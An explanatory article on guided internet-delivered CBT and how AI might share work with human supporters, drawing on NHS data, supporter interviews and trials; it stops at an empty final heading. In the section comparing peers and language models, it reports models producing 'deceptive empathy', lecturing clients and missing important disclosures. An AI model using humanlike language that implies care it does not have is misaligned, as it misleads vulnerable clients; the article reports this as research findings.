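# Digital therapy with humans in the loop: how AI and human helpers share the work, and what the evidence shows

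## How human-supported digital therapy works

Human-supported digital therapy is psychological treatment that a client works through mostly on a screen, while a human helper follows their progress remotely, writes or calls at intervals and watches for signs of danger. One established form is guided internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, or guided iCBT. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice how their thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another, and to practise changing them. Its lessons and exercises follow a set structure, which suits software. The helper may be a therapist, a peer or a supporter, meaning someone trained to guide clients through an online programme by short messages or calls. Clients who have a supporter tend to stay longer and improve more than clients who work alone, so anyone adding AI to such a service needs to know what the supporter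 does.

In England, for example, the National Health Service (NHS) began a national programme of talking therapy for adults with depression and anxiety in 2008. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018, updated 2024) reports that the programme saw 1.24 million people in 2022-23, and that more than 664,000 of them went on to a course of treatment. Digital programmes account for 7% of treatments, according to a government answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Services*. One supplier is SilverCloud Health, whose seven-module course Space from Depression is listed as fully compliant in NHS England's *Digitally enabled therapies assessment criteria*.

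Much of the published detail about supporters' daily work comes from *Project Talia*, a Microsoft Research collaboration with SilverCloud that has since ended. *Understanding the Information Needs and Practices of Human Supporters* (Thieme, 2021) reports the project's interviews with 15 supporters, most of them experienced, at one NHS organisation.

### One client's course

In the organisation that Thieme studied, the course starts with a face-to-face assessment to decide which level of treatment fits. Most of the English programme uses stepped care, in which a client gets the least intrusive treatment likely to work and moves up to a more intensive one if it fails. Guided iCBT is usually on the lower step, where the supporters are psychological wellbeing practitioners, typically psychology graduates with further training in brief, CBT-based work. Under national guidance, people with post-traumatic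 stress disorder, social anxiety disorder or more severe depression should go straight to a high-intensity therapist.

A client who qualifies for SilverCloud and chooses it gets an account, looks around the programme and then has a first treatment session with the supporter, usually by telephone. They discuss symptoms, goals and what the client will have to do alone, and they write a problem statement. The supporter offers sentence openings ("my main problem is", "this is triggered by", "I've stopped") and the client completes them, with some negotiation, to produce a short paragraph describing the problem in the client's own terms. Supporters refer back to it for the rest of the course when choosing what to recommend. Fewer than one client in ten skips the assessment call, and supporters find those clients much harder to write to.

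From here the client works alone, ideally at about one module a week. A module mixes text, video, audio, quizzes and other people's stories with interactive exercises, which SilverCloud calls tools. In one tool, the client breaks down an episode from their week into thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Supporters look closely at the tools because a finished exercise gives some sign that the client has tried to apply the idea, and often reveals a misunderstanding, while a page view shows only that somebody opened the page.

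Every week or two, the supporter reviews the client's progress. The client can choose a telephone call, for which the supporter sets aside 30 minutes, or a written message, for which the supporter sets aside 15. Telephone reviews were more common in this organisation. For a written review, the supporter opens a list of clients marked red if they have not logged in, yellow if they logged in but did little, and green if they used the programme. The supporter usually checks for risk first. A higher answer to the depression questionnaire's item on thoughts of self-harm and suicide raises a flag on the supporter's screen, and the supporter will often telephone the client to find out what is going on. Some warning signs are less obvious. One supporter noticed that a client who normally left comments had logged in only once that week, opened one page and written nothing. The client's scores had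 also risen a little. The supporter called and learned that the client's suicidal thoughts had become more frequent and more intense.

If nothing is urgent, the supporter skims the client's symptom scores, exercises and any messages, then writes a reply. In one sample message, the supporter praises a client called Jane for her effort that week, asks how she found a module on employment, notes that she has recognised how stress affects her body, and points her to a relaxation recording. Supporters can start from a template, and many keep the standard opening and ending but rewrite the middle. They can also unlock extra modules, which several of them enjoy doing. Thieme, Hanratty and colleagues, in *Designing Human-Centered AI for Mental Health*, report that a personalised review usually takes 10 to 15 minutes. That leaves little time for a client who writes pages of journal entries, who can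 be as hard to support as one who writes nothing. One supporter admitted to reading such entries in personal time.

Supporters discuss each client with a supervisor in regular case reviews, held at the start, four weeks in, and whenever scores have stalled or risk has appeared. Together they may change the programme or move the client to more intensive treatment.

Other services run the same platform, SilverCloud, under somewhat different rules. In the Irish public health service, supporters write weekly for the first six weeks and discharge anyone who has not engaged for three review periods in a row (Lee, Harty and colleagues, 2026, *Changes in Workplace Productivity and Estimated Cost Savings*). Discharged clients keep access to the programme, but supporters stop writing to them.

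### What the questionnaires measure

Clients fill in two short questionnaires throughout the course, and most of the research on it uses them too. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) lists nine symptoms of depression. The client rates how often each has been a problem, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so totals run from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety, with a maximum of 21. On both, the moderate range starts at 10. In its own statistics, the English programme counts somebody as a clinical case if they score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or at least 8 on the GAD-7.

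Scores like these wobble from one week to the next even when nothing much has changed. Reliable improvement is therefore a fall too large for measurement error to explain: 6 points or more on the PHQ-9, 4 or more on the GAD-7. In the SilverCloud research Thieme and colleagues applied each threshold to its own scale, one for depression and one for anxiety. The national statistic combines them. At least one score must fall by its threshold, and neither may rise by it. (For some conditions, such as panic disorder, a more specific questionnaire replaces the GAD-7.)

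A client counts as recovered if they began as a case on at least one scale and finished below the cut-off on both. A client can therefore recover without reliably improving, for example by going from 11 to 9 on the PHQ-9 and from 8 to 7 on the GAD-7. Someone who goes from 22 to 14 and from 18 to 13 has reliably improved and probably feels a good deal better, but has not recovered. Both measures are in use, and a service can look better on one than on the other. NHS Digital reported that 68.5% of the 58,029 courses of treatment that ended in June 2026 showed reliable improvement. Among those that had started at case level, 48.1% showed both reliable improvement and recovery. These figures cover every kind of talking therapy in the programme, so they don't show how well digital therapy works.

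English services collect the questionnaires at every session so that clients who leave early still have a recent score. Older services measured people only at the beginning and the end, so those clients had no final score. NHS England points out that they tended to do worse, so the services overestimated their results. The same problem matters when reading trials of these programmes.

Supporters are somewhat cautious about clients' scores. For example, a teacher's anxiety may rise during the school holidays because they lose the structure of term. One supporter disliked congratulating clients on a lower score because it might not match how they felt. Supporters usually deal with this by asking the client, which takes time in a written service.

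### What written contact leaves out

Therapists use the term therapeutic alliance for the bond between client and helper, together with their agreement on goals and how to reach them. The supporters Thieme interviewed were sure that it matters online too. They said that clients who feel somebody cares use the programme more, say more and do better. The interviews did not test this professional belief against outcomes. They are more useful as a record of what makes the bond hard to build.

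Much of the skill that new supporters bring from training consists of small signals, such as a sympathetic tone, eye contact, and the "yes" that shows they are still listening. They cannot use any of these in a written review. Some trainees are already nervous about telephone work because they expected to sit in a room with people, and written reviews remove tone of voice as well. Most of the supporters said they needed six months to a year or more to feel confident.

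Slower replies also make it harder for helpers to notice that they have misread a problem. In person, they can often see this at once in the client's reaction. One supporter described trying to work out from scattered entries whether a client's stress came from the commute or from too much work. The only way to check was to ask in the next message and hope for an answer before the following review. The platform did not show whether the client had read the message. Supporters also do not see what a client has written until the day of the review, and some clients, perhaps not realising this, had used the message box to say that they were in crisis. One supporter had started discouraging messages for that reason.

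Clients sometimes doubt that a person is writing to them. Supporters told Thieme that they try not to seem like a robot or an auto-responder. They sign with their own name beside a photograph, copy a client's smileys, and ask about personal details such as a sick daughter. One thought replying at a set time helped, because an instant answer looks automatic. Supporters can feel this doubt too. One said that when writing to a client without an assessment call first, "you genuinely feel like a computer software system".

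Some clients choose written contact because they do not want to speak to anyone, so it is not simply a weaker version of talking. One supporter said that anonymity was the whole appeal for them. Telephone support can also leave clients wanting more. In *Implementing internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy in healthcare services*, Duffy, Richards and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven SilverCloud clients in an English service, all of whom had telephone support. The clients were positive overall but wanted more information from their supporter about how to use the programme. Seven interviews are too few to settle much, but they suggest that some of what clients miss is plain guidance.

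### Where AI can enter

AI can join this arrangement in three places, which differ in who produces the words that reach the client.

The most modest option is for AI to inform the supporter. Software analyses the client's scores, logins or journal entries and gives the supporter information such as a summary, a warning of risk or a forecast of whether the client will improve. The supporter still decides what to do and writes the message. They may also catch a wrong forecast because they know, for example, that the client has just changed jobs. But a supporter with 15 minutes has to spend some of that time reading the extra information, and Thieme warns against simply giving supporters more of it.

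AI can also propose the next module, suggest a better phrase or draft a whole message. The supporter accepts, edits or rejects each suggestion and sends the final message. Templates already work a little like this, except that supporters mostly write those themselves and know what is in them. AI suggestions could affect morale as well as accuracy. Supporters who enjoy choosing which module to unlock may feel that a system proposing the "optimal" one has taken over part of the job they valued.

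In the remaining arrangement, AI talks to the client and a clinician oversees it. Wysa's chatbot programme for generalised anxiety roughly follows this arrangement. The client goes through seven conversations, with four daily chatbot check-ins between one conversation and the next, and a therapist can view the client's progress and data. NHS England rated the programme partially compliant in 2024 because it was too new to have enough research on its effects. Oversight might mean that a clinician approves each reply before the client sees it, or that they read a sample of transcripts the following month.

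"Human in the loop" also has both a strict and a loose meaning. Strictly, it means that a person can see and change what an AI system does before or while it affects a client, as when a supporter edits a draft before sending it. Companies also use the phrase much more loosely, for systems that experts design and monitor but in which no human helper takes part in the conversation.

In *What AI With “Human-in-the-Loop” Means at Lyra* (2026), Lyra Health, an American company that provides mental health care through employers, uses the phrase for three kinds of work. Clinical experts help set safety rules, check training data and review how the AI performs in use. Clinicians look over clients' exchanges with the AI, helped by AI-written summaries, and keep control of treatment decisions. A care team, on duty day and night, steps in when the software detects signs of suicide, self-harm or violence.

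All of this may make the service safer, but only the care team's part comes close to having a human in the loop in the strict sense. An expert who helped design the system cannot change a message it is about to send. A clinician who reads the exchange afterwards can use it in the next appointment, but the client has already received the AI's answer. The care team can intervene in time to help, but it depends on the software to alert it. On Lyra's description, a client whose distress the software misses could finish a whole conversation before any person sees it.

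## Deciding what the AI does and what the person keeps

A service that wants to add AI can begin by listing the tasks its helpers do. For each task, the designer asks what the client gets out of it, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether anyone would notice the mistake in time to correct it. After answering these questions, the designer gives the task to software, a person or a mixture of the two. Designers who start instead from what the software does well tend to hand over whatever is easiest to automate, including tasks that clients may value because a person does them.

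A supporter's message might help a client because of the advice in it or because it shows that somebody is paying attention. The message looks the same either way, so it is hard to tell what the client gets from it. Researchers have mostly studied this indirectly, by giving different groups similar programmes with different amounts of human help.

### What human guidance adds

They usually express the result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. A g of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

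The clearest benefit of human guidance is that clients complete more of the programme. *Impact of guidance on intervention adherence in computerised interventions* (Musiat, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies, mostly of depression and anxiety. Guided clients completed more of the material (g = 0.29), and full completion was 12% higher on average. Guidance also improves symptoms a little. Ten trials in eating disorders have directly compared guided with unguided self-help, and a 2025 meta-analysis, *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders*, found an advantage of 0.26 for guidance.

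Most of those comparisons are between human guidance and little or no guidance. For designers considering AI, the relevant comparison is with automated guidance, such as reminders and computer-generated feedback, where the difference in symptoms narrows to about 0.11. At that size, a randomly chosen client with human guidance would have a better result than a randomly chosen client with automated guidance about 53 times in 100. The advantage of human guidance is larger for adherence, meaning how much of the programme clients complete, at roughly 0.26 to 0.29.

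For depression, researchers have also compared several grades of support. Measured against usual care, individual clinical feedback from therapists has an effect of about 0.42, brief and fairly standard feedback from coaches 0.31, automated feedback 0.30, and help with technical problems alone 0.15. Most of the differences between grades are too small to be sure of, and many of the comparisons are indirect because few trials test two grades against each other. The ranking also depends on what happens before treatment. The grades did not differ significantly in trials where clients first had some contact with a person, usually a screening or a diagnostic interview, but therapist support was clearly the best in trials without that contact. Although the two sets of trials probably differ in other ways too, a service that begins with an assessment and a telephone call may give clients part of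 the benefit of human contact before the first written review.

People can also adhere more to a programme without their symptoms improving more. In a 2024 randomised trial, *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students*, students with a human guide completed more sessions and optional modules than students with a computer guide, but their symptoms improved no more. Neither group improved significantly more over time than students who received only usual care, about a quarter of whom saw a mental health professional.

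*An individual participant data meta-analysis of predictors of adherence to internet-based interventions* (Tong, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues, 2026) combined the records of 8,082 people from 71 depression trials. It found that people who completed more modules of a programme ended up less depressed, even after allowing for how depressed they were at the start. This may be partly because people who are beginning to feel better find it easier to keep going. Younger people, men, people with less education and people in work completed less, and the analysis found no sign that guidance changed this pattern.

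Karyotaki, Efthimiou and Sanz (2021), in *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, found that guidance helped most in moderate to severe depression. In mild depression, guided and unguided programmes did about equally well. A service short of supporters could reasonably give their time first to clients with more severe depression.

### Being answerable to somebody

One common explanation for the effect on adherence is accountability, meaning that clients do the work because they expect somebody to notice whether they have. *Dropout in self-guided web-based interventions for depression*, a commentary on research into who drops out, treats this as already known. Supporters also described it in *Understanding the Information Needs and Practices of Human Supporters*, the interview study from Project Talia. One said that clients are more likely to have tried a technique if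 they expect a call in two weeks and know the supporter will ask about it. With written reviews, the supporter said, "they can hide away a little bit more". Another had clients who logged in on the day of the appointment just to say they had done something, and now tells people at the outset that the platform shows when they logged in.

The students' results fit this account, since someone who logs in to avoid letting a supporter down may finish a session without getting much from it. The account fits less well with *Guided versus unguided internet-administered emotional awareness and expression therapy*, a 2026 trial for people with persistent physical symptoms. Therapists sent each guided client an average of nearly 16 messages of about 244 words, but these clients submitted only slightly more homework than unguided ones (7.5 assignments against 6.8), a difference that could easily be due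 to chance. Both groups did most of the assigned work, so accountability may have had little room to increase it.

Human support may also work by explaining the parts of a programme that clients find difficult. *Implementing Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression and Anxiety in Adults*, a 2025 systematic review, lists this among the needs that clients express. The distinction matters for AI because software can explain the difference between a thought and a feeling at any hour, but it is much less clear that a client would feel answerable to it. Clients may also stop feeling answerable to a human supporter if they suspect that nobody reads their work, even when the supporter reads all of it.

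The accountability of a review date can weigh on somebody who is already struggling. One supporter told Thieme about a client who wanted to give up therapy and did not want to come to her appointment, but was glad afterwards that she had come.

### Working through the tasks

The interviews contain enough detail to try the procedure on real work. Each of the 15 supporters talked for an hour, nearly all by video, about how they review a client, how they make feedback personal and what information they lack. Thieme then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts and settled on six:

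- understanding the client's problem, progress and risks
- judging how the client is using the programme
- seeing what the client has and has not understood
- finding the relevant information, against the clock, when there is too much or too little of it
- forming a therapeutic alliance
- building the supporter's own skill and confidence

Twelve of the 15 participants rated themselves above intermediate level, so much of what they said about beginners came from memory or from training others. The divisions of work suggested below are inferred from what they described, not from trials comparing different divisions.

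The two kinds of error differ most in risk checks, where a false alarm leads to an unnecessary phone call but a missed warning could lead to a death. This is a reason for software to monitor continuously and raise alarms readily. It could scan each message as soon as the client sends it instead of waiting for the day of the review. But the signs that supporters described often depend on knowing the person. A client with suicidal thoughts who stops drinking may be getting better, or may want a clear head to act on those thoughts. An isolated farmer may have the means of suicide to hand. So software can add people to the list of clients to call, but it should not remove anyone, and a person should make the calls. False alarms should still be limited, because supporters who keep calling and finding nothing wrong may stop responding quickly.

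Reviewing progress is partly clerical. One supporter opened two windows side by side to compare a client's activity with the previous review, and said a simple table with one set of numbers under the other would be "amazing". Others wanted to know how long clients spent on the programme, since a single login could mean two minutes or two hours. Both requests need little AI, and a supporter can usually spot a wrong count.

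Interpreting the numbers is harder. Supporters recognised some clients who rush through most of the programme in one or two logins, and others who read steadily but never fill in an exercise. Thieme suggests that machine learning might pick out such patterns, or predict that a client will probably do nothing before the next review. At present supporters find that out on the day of the review, and one estimated that 25 to 30% of clients disengage. A forecast would give supporters time to get in touch, but they would still have to ask whether the client had stopped because of exams, a crisis or boredom.

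Supporters show clients that they have read a journal entry by mentioning something in it. A summary of a long journal would save time, but it can easily leave out the one sentence that mattered. It would probably be better for the software to point the supporter to passages in the client's own words, which would still reduce the amount of reading.

A client who gets written reviews sees little of the supporter beyond the messages. The supporter can correct a factual error the following week, but a cold or generic message is harder to repair because the client may stop writing without saying why. In *What therapists do during guidance in individually tailored internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy*, Aminoff, Bielinski and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,055 messages from six trainee therapists to 62 clients. Clients who got more praise and other reinforcement for work they had done tended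 to improve more (a correlation of 0.33), and an unsupportive tone was associated with more reports of negative effects (0.35). Both correlations are modest, and the first may partly reflect that clients who do more work give the therapist more to praise.

Some parts of a supporter's message are easier to hand over to AI than others. Clients often enter a thought in the box for feelings, or try to solve a worry about something that may never happen. The explanation they need is much the same each time, so AI could draft it. But when a supporter asks after a client's sick daughter, the question matters mainly because a person remembered her. AI could remind the supporter about the daughter, but the supporter should decide whether to ask.

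A service can step up a client's care too late or too early. Supporters said that trauma, abuse or panic attacks sometimes come to light only after the client has started, by which time the client may have spent weeks on an unsuitable programme. But if the service moved people up at the first score that showed no improvement, it would fill high-intensity therapists' lists with clients who might have recovered without the move. Supporters already take this decision to supervision, and AI could help by getting the right clients on to the agenda sooner. The supporter, the supervisor and the client should still decide, partly because somebody will have to explain the move to the client.

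### Choosing modules, and what supporters stand to lose

Choosing the next module looks like the easiest task to hand to the AI if we consider only the harm a mistake would do. If the choice is poor, the client spends a week on something of little use and the supporter then changes the plan. Supporters mostly keep to the programme's order anyway; one said "nine times out of ten". It is also unclear whether expert choice improves results much. Aminoff and colleagues studied a treatment in which therapists chose from 15 modules for each client, but note that tailored programmes have not necessarily done better than standard ones.

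Supporters enjoy unlocking extra modules, on problems such as sleep, grief or self-esteem, which is the reason to hesitate before having the platform propose them. "I love to unlock stuff", one supporter said. Another unlocks the relaxation module for every client. Three wanted more freedom, such as being able to combine modules from different programmes. Thieme argues that unlocking gives supporters a sense of agency and purpose, which they could lose if the platform proposed an "optimal" module instead. The system would get the credit for a good proposal, and a supporter who disagreed would have to defend overruling something labelled optimal.

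Nobody in the study had used such a system, so the loss is a prediction. Supporters may also enjoy choosing a module, but unlocking the same one for everybody is not very personal. A service could still get most of the benefit without the label. The software might show two or three modules that clients with similar difficulties had found useful, give the reasons, and let the supporter pick. It could also remind supporters which modules the programme has. One supporter had spent a while sending clients separate information before realising that there was already a module on the same topic.

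Thieme sets out four cautions for designers, called design sensitivities. The unlocking example belongs to the one on empowering supporters, which is that AI should widen what they can do and build their competence, without competing with them. The second, on efficiency, is that new information has to let supporters reply faster or give the client something better, because they have no spare time. The third, on human touch, is that standardising messages could remove each supporter's own style and add to clients' doubts that a real person is writing. The fourth is that supporters need some way of knowing whether their help works.

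### Strengthening the client's other relationships

Thieme's cautions mostly concern the supporter and the client, while Shukla, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship-Centered Care*, consider everyone in the client's life. They argue that designers of therapy chatbots often try to strengthen the client's bond with the software, since people who feel a bond keep using it. They warn of "relational displacement", in which a client gets used to an AI that is always available and never judges them, and gradually puts less effort into the harder work of maintaining relationships with family, friends and a therapist. They want AI to help clients with those relationships instead of simulating one.

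They base their argument on Self-Determination Theory, a theory of motivation which holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection with others). In their view, software can offer only the appearance of relatedness. They combine the theory with an existing framework for responsible AI, which covers six levels, from a person's decision to adopt a technology to its effects on society. At each level they ask what would help the client's relationships with other people. For example, an app that invites clients to share their feelings with it could instead help them draft a message to someone they trust. Clients could work through a thought record, the standard CBT exercise for examining a troubling thought, with a person they choose. Providers would judge the service partly by whether clients had more supportive contact with other people, and give less weight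 to time spent in the app.

Shukla and colleagues argue for their model but leave testing it to future work. The weakest part of their argument is the claim that clients who confide in software see less of their friends. There is plenty of reason to think that relationships matter to wellbeing, but that does not show that this displacement happens. Clients could even see more of their friends, if rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI makes it easier to have. Shukla and colleagues also accept that their approach could harm people in acute crisis or people with no human support, who have no loved one to contact when told to do so.

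A service that already has supporters could try some of this quite cheaply. For example, the software might suggest that a client show a finished exercise to their supporter, who would then have something to reply to.

### Peers and language models compared

Knowing what people and AI are each good at helps in dividing the work between them. Many studies compare single replies, and AI tends to do well in them. In one, licensed health professionals preferred a language model's answers to physicians' answers in 78.6% of cases. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) compares whole sessions instead, because therapy is a conversation with many turns.

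Seven CBT-trained peer counsellors from an online support platform spent 18 months refining written instructions for several language models. They tested the instructions in 110 self-counselling sessions and discussed the results in 60 weekly focus groups. The researchers then took 27 public transcripts of CBT sessions led by human peers, kept the clients' words, and had a model generate new counsellor responses, so no vulnerable client had to talk to an untested system. Three licensed clinical psychologists evaluated the sessions.

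The peers picked up subtle cues, fitted CBT to the client's values and culture, and built rapport through small talk and stories about themselves. Sometimes they did too much of this and the session lost focus. The models kept more closely to CBT methods and taught the client more about them, but they also lectured, imposed solutions and took up too much of the conversation. They often failed to distinguish clinically important disclosures from trivial ones. They also produced what Iftikhar and colleagues call deceptive empathy, language so humanlike that a client might expect real care behind it.

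These findings have limits. The clients' words came from conversations with people, so a client could not object to a model's lecture or change the subject, and a live exchange might have gone differently. The study first appeared in 2024, and newer models may no longer have some of these problems. The peers were not therapists, and both they and the models sometimes departed from standard practice in ways that could harm a client.

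Even so, the strengths look complementary. In a combined session, the peer could lead the conversation while software tracked the CBT steps and flagged any that had been skipped. The results give less support for letting a model decide which part of a client's story matters, which is another reason for a supporter to look at the original text before relying on an AI summary of a long journal.

### The case for letting AI work alone

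All of this assumes there is a helper to share the work with. The United States has about 30 psychologists for every 100,000 people, and Iftikhar and colleagues doubt that training more professionals will be enough to change that. Roughly two-thirds of people with depression do not get adequate treatment. If every client must have a supporter, the number of supporters limits how many clients even a good programme can take.

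In an invented example, a service has enough supporters for 100 clients, half of whom improve. Without supporters, it could offer the same programme to 1,000 people, 40% of whom improve. Each client is then less likely to improve, but 400 people get better instead of 50. Some of them would have improved anyway, but the difference is still large. *Implementing Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression and Anxiety in Adults* reviews research that includes a similar argument, that unguided treatment has small effects and is most useful when a health system offers it to very many people.

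The trial evidence gives this case some support. Automated feedback did about as well as brief coaching for depression, and guidance added little for people with mild symptoms. Software can also answer at any hour, while a supporter may not see a message for a week. If a supporter is compulsory, a mildly depressed client who would rather not deal with anybody could wait longer, and the supporter may not help.

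But the sum changes if the 1,000 people are mostly those who needed help least, or if a failed attempt puts them off seeking help again. It also changes for people in danger. Trials often leave them out, so good average results provide little evidence about leaving such clients alone with software. The trial behind Aminoff and colleagues' study, for example, excluded people at risk of suicide. Organisations can also overestimate what a replacement will do. The National Eating Disorders Association replaced its helpline staff with a wellness chatbot and suspended it five days later.

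On present evidence, it is hard to justify requiring a supporter throughout treatment for every client with mild depression, particularly if a person has already assessed them. The requirement is much easier to justify for clients with severe symptoms or signs of risk.

A more decisive trial would randomly assign people to the same programme with a human supporter, with support they knew came from an AI, or with no support. It would include people with moderate and severe depression and follow them for months after the programme ended. If AI support proved non-inferior on both symptoms and modules completed, meaning that any shortfall against human support stayed within a margin fixed in advance, the case for requiring a human supporter would be weak for clients like those in the trial. There would be a strong case for requiring one if people with AI support dropped out more often, or if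 supporters caught dangers that the software missed.

The argument about reach needs different evidence, which should show how many new users would otherwise have had no help and how many of them got better, not just how many opened accounts. Researchers could also test relational displacement fairly directly by asking clients, before treatment and for some months afterwards, how often they see or talk to the people close to them. If that contact fell more among clients with AI support than among the others, the data would give some support to Shukla and colleagues' worry. If it held steady or rose, designers would have less reason to steer clients away from an AI they find helpful.

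## Showing helpers how their actions affect clients

Supporters often cannot tell whether a message helped. Several of those interviewed for *Understanding the Information Needs and Practices of Human Supporters* described this uncertainty. One said that if a client doesn't thank them, "you can question what you contributed to that". Almost their only explicit feedback came from a questionnaire about the client's experience, which the service sends at the end of treatment, too late for the supporter to change anything for that client.

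Supporters in guided iCBT have less chance to see how their actions affect clients than they would in a consulting room. The programme does most of the teaching, so the supporter is rarely there when a client grasps an idea or gives up on it. Supporters wanted earlier and more frequent feedback on whether their messages were useful, and they wanted to know why clients dropped out. One was "not so fussed" about hearing that they were a good supporter, and would much rather learn that a particular way of doing the reviews had helped.

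Relational feedback shows a helper how their messages or actions affected the client and the relationship. To produce it, a service has to choose which of the helper's actions to record, which of the client's responses to link them to, how long to wait for a response, and how to word the result.

### From a message to a response

Software can easily count the questions in a helper's message and phrases such as "well done", and check whether the message repeats something from the client's journal. Earlier research gives some idea of which actions are worth recording. *Understanding Client Support Strategies to Improve Clinical Outcomes* (Chikersal, Belgrave and colleagues, 2020) describes a study by Paxling and colleagues of 490 emails from therapists to clients. Clients completed more modules when therapists praised work already done, encouraged them to use what they had learned, prompted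 the next task and showed that they understood the client's situation. Of these actions, only praise for completed work was also associated with better outcomes. Clients tended to do worse when therapists let deadlines slip.

Understanding is much harder to record than praise, since a supporter can repeat a client's phrase without understanding what the client meant. In *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues used software to label what therapists said in recorded sessions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human raters, the software scored 0.83 for open questions but only 0.61 for reflections, in which the therapist gives back what the client has said, sometimes adding meaning. Part of the difficulty was that the software transcribed about three words in ten incorrectly. Written messages don't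 need transcribing, but a service would still do well to start with the actions that software recognises reliably.

Replies are the quickest client response to measure, but they are easy to misread. *Supporting Therapeutic Relationships and Communication about Mental Health* (2013) found that many clients of MindBalance, an early treatment programme on the SilverCloud platform, felt supported by having a person there even though they hardly interacted with that person. A client who never writes back may therefore be getting what they need.

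An unfriendly reply is not necessarily a bad sign either. *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling* (2023) divides counsellors' remarks into supportive and challenging ones. Clients reacted negatively to 4.77% of challenges and 2.87% of supportive remarks, and challenges more often made them defensive. But challenges also more often led clients to expand on what they had said. If a service counted only pleasant replies as a success, helpers would gradually learn from its feedback to stop challenging clients.

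Returning to the programme is a better sign of effort, particularly if the client finishes an exercise. The service can also ask clients to rate the alliance, usually with a standard questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory. This is the most direct measure of the relationship, but each rating takes the client some time, so most messages won't have one.

Symptoms are the most important client response and the hardest to trace to a message. *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* examined how strongly what therapists did and discussed correlated with three outcomes. The correlation was 0.43 for clients' engagement and 0.46 for their satisfaction, but 0.13 for change on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question on self-harm. Squaring these correlations suggests that the content can account for roughly 18% of the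 variation between clients in engagement, 21% in satisfaction and less than 2% in symptom change. A service that can measure only engagement and satisfaction should be cautious about concluding that its clients are getting better.

The delay before measuring a message's effect matters because the first symptom score afterwards may mostly reflect the time before the client read it. SilverCloud's clients see a new message when they next log in, and the platform then prompts them to fill in the questionnaires. They may do so minutes after reading the message, and the PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks. It would make more sense to count logins and exercises during the week after the client opens the message, and to look at symptoms over several reviews. The platform would need to record when the client opened the message as well as when the supporter sent it.

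Finally, the service has to put the result into words. "You asked Maria two questions. She answered the one about sleep and skipped the one about work" would be more useful than "Your empathy score was 3 out of 5", which doesn't show the supporter what to change. The supporter can check both facts about Maria's answers and may know why she avoided the subject of work. Feedback about a pattern across many clients should give the number of cases and avoid claiming a cause. For example, "Clients who had stopped logging in came back slightly more often after a longer message" is safer than "Longer messages bring clients back".

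Grades for individual supporters are also mostly noise over short periods. If a supporter sends 30 messages a month and each has a 60% chance of a reply, the monthly reply rate will usually land between 45% and 75% by luck alone. A fall from 70% to 50% could therefore be chance, but the supporter may worry and look for a mistake they didn't make.

### The SilverCloud message study

The 2020 study by Chikersal and colleagues, part of the same project as the interviews, shows what a service might learn from its supporters' messages. They analysed 234,735 messages from 3,481 supporters to 54,104 clients on SilverCloud's programme for depression and anxiety. To protect privacy, they used counts and scores and had no access to identifying information.

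The researchers first estimated how well each supporter's clients did. Clients with severe symptoms tend to improve more from one week to the next, so comparing raw falls in scores would have favoured supporters with the most unwell clients. Instead, for each message with a score before and after it, the researchers compared the client's change with the typical change for clients who started from the same score.

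They then averaged the results for each supporter, both by message and by client. In their example, a supporter sends six messages to client A, who improves by one point more than expected after each, and four to client B, who never improves more than expected. The average is 0.6 by message and 0.5 by client. Averaging by client keeps one client who receives many messages from inflating a supporter's average. They calculated the average size of the change and the share of messages followed by better-than-expected improvement, each by message and by client, for both depression and anxiety, which made eight figures per supporter.

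A clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases, used these figures to sort the supporters who had enough scored messages into high-outcome (438), medium-outcome (767) and low-outcome (393) groups. The researchers then used word lists to compare 23 language features in about 90,000 messages from the high and low groups.

Supporters write differently to different clients, so the researchers also grouped the messages by the client's situation just before each one was sent: how many pages the client had viewed, how much they had shared, how many messages they had already received, and their current depression and anxiety scores. They looked for differences in language that appeared in most of these situations.

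Messages from the high-outcome group contained more positive words, and fewer that expressed sadness or fear, than those from the low-outcome group. They also contained "we" and "us" more often. They had more encouraging phrases, though these were surprisingly scarce overall, at about one in every 2.6 messages. They had more action verbs and more words about dealing with other people, such as "help", "call", "discuss" and "share", and fewer abstract words such as "think", "know" and "understand". They were also shorter, averaging 177 words against 214.

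The finding on length reversed for clients who had viewed and shared nothing since the last review. With them, short messages were more typical of the low-outcome group. Using "we" and avoiding words of fear also distinguished the high-outcome group most clearly with these clients. With very engaged clients, the groups differed more clearly in concrete language and references to social behaviour.

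Supporters' templates may explain the reversal. The supporters in the interview study had standard messages for clients who had done nothing before a review, and some experienced supporters who otherwise wrote from scratch still used them. A short message to an inactive client may therefore often be an unedited template, while a long one shows that a supporter wrote it personally. With active clients, a message may be short because the supporter chose which points to answer. Experienced supporters said that trainees tend to respond to everything a client has written, which can overwhelm the client.

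The study has several weaknesses as a guide to what supporters should write. Only 77,006 messages, about a third, had client scores from both before and after the message, so the grouping is least informative about clients who stopped filling in questionnaires. Word lists also miss meaning, counting "good" as positive even in "not good". A clustering algorithm set to produce three groups will do so whether or not supporters really differ.

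The last objection is fairly weak, because if the groups were just the product of luck, their language would probably not have differed so consistently. But something else could have produced both the language and the outcomes. Suppose one region has better-off clients, who recover faster, and a service manager who likes cheerful templates. Supporters there would write more positive words and their clients would have better outcomes, even if the words made no difference. Chikersal and colleagues present their findings as correlations and call for further research to validate them.

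### Why a correlation can mislead

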